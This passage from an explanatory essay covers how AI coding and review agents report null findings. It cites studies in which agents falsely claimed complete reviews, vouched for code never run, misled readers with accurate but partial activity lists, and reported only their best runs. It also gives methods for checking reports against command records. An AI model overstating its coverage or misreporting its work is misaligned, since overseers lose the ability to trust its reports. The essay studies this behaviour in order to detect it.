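In another case, an agent rebuilt a plug-in for OpenCode and tested whether the plug-in would start, using a stand-in for the real program. The test took 19 milliseconds and passed. The agent assured the user that the plug-in would start without hanging, but it hung on the user's next attempt. The test was genuine, but it could not have detected a fault in how the plug-in worked with OpenCode itself. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent should have reported the successful test and added that startup in OpenCode "remains to be checked".

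When doctors record an examination, they list the relevant negatives, which are the signs they looked for and didn't find. For a patient with a headache, "no fever, no stiff neck, no weakness in the arms or legs" is much more useful than "examination normal". Each of those signs would have pointed to a dangerous cause, such as meningitis or a stroke, so the next doctor can tell which causes the first one considered. A long list of irrelevant negatives, such as normal ankles, wouldn't help because they have almost no bearing on the headache.

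The other habit is to tell patients when to return, as in watchful waiting. For the headache, a doctor would say to return at once if it suddenly gets much worse or a fever develops. This advice limits the harm from a mistaken null finding because the patient knows which signs would reveal the mistake and can watch for them. It works best when those signs appear early enough for treatment to help. Similarly, a software reviewer can name the error message or customer complaint that should make someone look again. For a fault that gives no visible sign, such as a slow leak of private data, a team would have to set up monitoring or schedule another review.

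Consider the earlier example of a customer who complained that invoice totals were wrong on orders with a discount. A poor report might read:

> I thoroughly reviewed the discount code and ran comprehensive tests. All tests pass and the totals are correct. I found no issues.

A good report on the same code might read:

> I could not reproduce the wrong total in the current version, 2.4. The customer's order comes to £86.40, which matches my calculation by hand. Three other orders are also correct: £45.00 with a 10% discount, £31.20 with a £5 voucher and £58.00 with both. Version 2.3, which the customer was using, gives £91.20 for the customer's order, so this test detects the reported fault. I read all of the discount code and the part of the invoice code that calls it. I did not read the tax code or test refunds, foreign currencies or orders with several vouchers, so I would have missed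 a fault that appears only there. I think a fault in ordinary discounted orders is unlikely. I would look again if a customer using version 2.4 reports a wrong total, or if anyone changes the order in which the program applies discounts and tax.

The poor report may describe exactly the same work, but a reader can't tell, because "thorough" and "comprehensive" don't show which faults the tests would have caught. The result from version 2.3 is the most valuable evidence in the good report, because it serves the same purpose as a planted fault without the team having to plant one. The reader can also see that the report gives no assurance about refunds.

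A model could invent every detail of the good report, but that would be riskier because anyone with a copy of version 2.3 can run the customer's order and check whether the total is £91.20.

### Claims that don't match the work

Agents often claim more than they have done. In the main experiment by Smyth and colleagues, the agents left at least one file unopened in 774 of 1,140 reviews (67.9%), even though a single distinctive line was enough for a file to count as opened. Every collection fit in the models' context windows, so the task was feasible. In 52.8% of the incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete. In another 27.5% it didn't disclose the gap, and it admitted leaving files out in only 19.6%.

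Even if all 366 agents that opened every file had claimed a complete review, only 366 of 775 such claims (47%) would have been true. In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full.

Some agents misled readers without making a false statement. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a payments service, but it had never opened 85 of them, and it missed two of the four planted defects. Compiling a file shows that a computer can translate it, which an agent can do without reading the file. A long, accurate list of activities like this one can hide thin coverage better than a short report would.

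Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. If the chance of a fault was 10% beforehand and there are no false alarms, a report that nothing is wrong would lower it to about 6.1% when it comes from the first group and 3.5% when it comes from the second. Agents that admitted to gaps missed even more, 77%, partly because many of these admissions came from reviews of the proofs, where the defects were hardest to notice. Admitting gaps is therefore no sign of a good search, but it tells the reader where to look next. In one review, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and that 113 unread ones "are the main gap in what I'm telling you".

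When Smyth and colleagues required each of six models to split the work among several copies of itself, the share of planted defects reported rose from 50% to 70%. Among the reviews that were still incomplete, the share that misled the reader also rose, from 81% to 94%. But far fewer reviews were incomplete, so misleading reports fell from about 46% of all reviews to 31%, which is an improvement for someone who simply receives a report.

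These rates shouldn't be applied to every task, because the researchers designed the collections to make thorough review demanding and found that simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The rates also depend on a language model's judgement of whether each agent had claimed full coverage, although the model gave the same verdict in all eight repetitions for 91% of the incomplete reviews.

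Evidence from ordinary work is similar. Yang and colleagues examined 435 reports that coding agents gave developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. Most of these were not null findings. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents retracted or corrected when a user challenged them, 69% overstated what the work had achieved, and only 6% misreported the result of a check. The sessions came from developers who chose to publish their logs, so the rate may differ inside companies.

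Sometimes the check is real but applies to the wrong thing. One agent released a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health check had passed, but for the previous version, because the new one had not started yet.

In other cases, nobody ran the check. *AgentSWE* (2026) tests whether coding agents can build other agents. In tasks that required creating or improving an agent, it found nine final reports that the records contradicted. All nine claimed the work was complete, and in four of them the agent vouched for code that had never been run in its final form. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion conflicted with the records. That supports trusting a report more when it admits its limits, though 21 reports without a conflict are still compatible with an error rate of up to 13%, by the formula behind the rule of three (at 95% confidence).

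*Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites MLR-Bench, a 2025 benchmark in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases its researchers inspected. It also describes agents that ran many nearly identical experiments and submitted the best result, with little or no mention of the others. A reviewer could do the same with a report that nothing is wrong, rerunning an unreliable test until it passed and reporting only the last run. *Beyond fabrication* cautions that this evidence comes almost entirely from expert review or a single model acting as judge.

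Some studies found that agents skip their checks, but in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), the two agents whose commands the researcher could read, Claude Code and Codex CLI, ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps. The study still confirmed 13 exaggerated claims among the agents it covered. In one, the agent OpenCode reported that its one test passed, but its code passed none of the three hidden tests. Knowing that an agent ran its tests therefore helps little unless you also know what the tests cover.

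Smyth and colleagues suggest that training rewards work that looks finished, because graders can't always tell whether it is. They didn't test this, but OpenAI has given a similar explanation for its o3 model's false claims about its own actions. In response, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, but they still misled the reader in 94% of their incomplete reviews. Admitting that a task is impossible may be a different skill from admitting to having stopped halfway through a tedious task.

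Newer models may be more reliable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to falsely claim to have completed a task. This is Anthropic's own assessment, which also found that the model was more willing than recent Claude models to say things it knew to be false when instructed to.

### Checking the report against the record

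A reader who doubts a report can include that doubt in the calculation. Suppose an agent says it ran a search that catches 80% of faults, but there is only a 50% chance that it did, and otherwise it did nothing useful. The search's effective sensitivity is then 40%, so a report of no faults lowers a 10% chance of a fault to about 6.3%. If the reader confirms that the search took place, the chance falls to 2.2%. Confirming this may take less effort than ordering a second review.

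The best way to check the agent's report is to look at the record of its commands, because an agent that has made a false claim may repeat it when questioned. If the agent claims to have read 240 files, the reader can choose five at random and see whether their contents appear in the record. If the agent skipped half of the files, the chance that it read all five is only about 3%. If it skipped 5% of them, the chance is about 77%, so checking five files will usually miss a gap that small. A program that compares the record with the full list of files can find gaps of any size.

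Models can do some of this checking too. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with the record of the work, guided by the kinds of false claim they had found earlier. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged about 2% of the faithful ones. When they asked the same model only "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?", it caught 60% and wrongly flagged about 4%.

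The detector also reports a null finding when it raises no objection to a claim. Going by its scores, about a fifth of the claims in the test were unfaithful, so believing every claim would have been right about 80% of the time. Of the claims the detector didn't object to, 96.7% were faithful, compared with 90.2% when the simple question was used instead. Some of the detector's false alarms came from demanding too much proof. For example, it objected that an agent had not confirmed that an installation created a certain file, although a successful installation normally creates that file.
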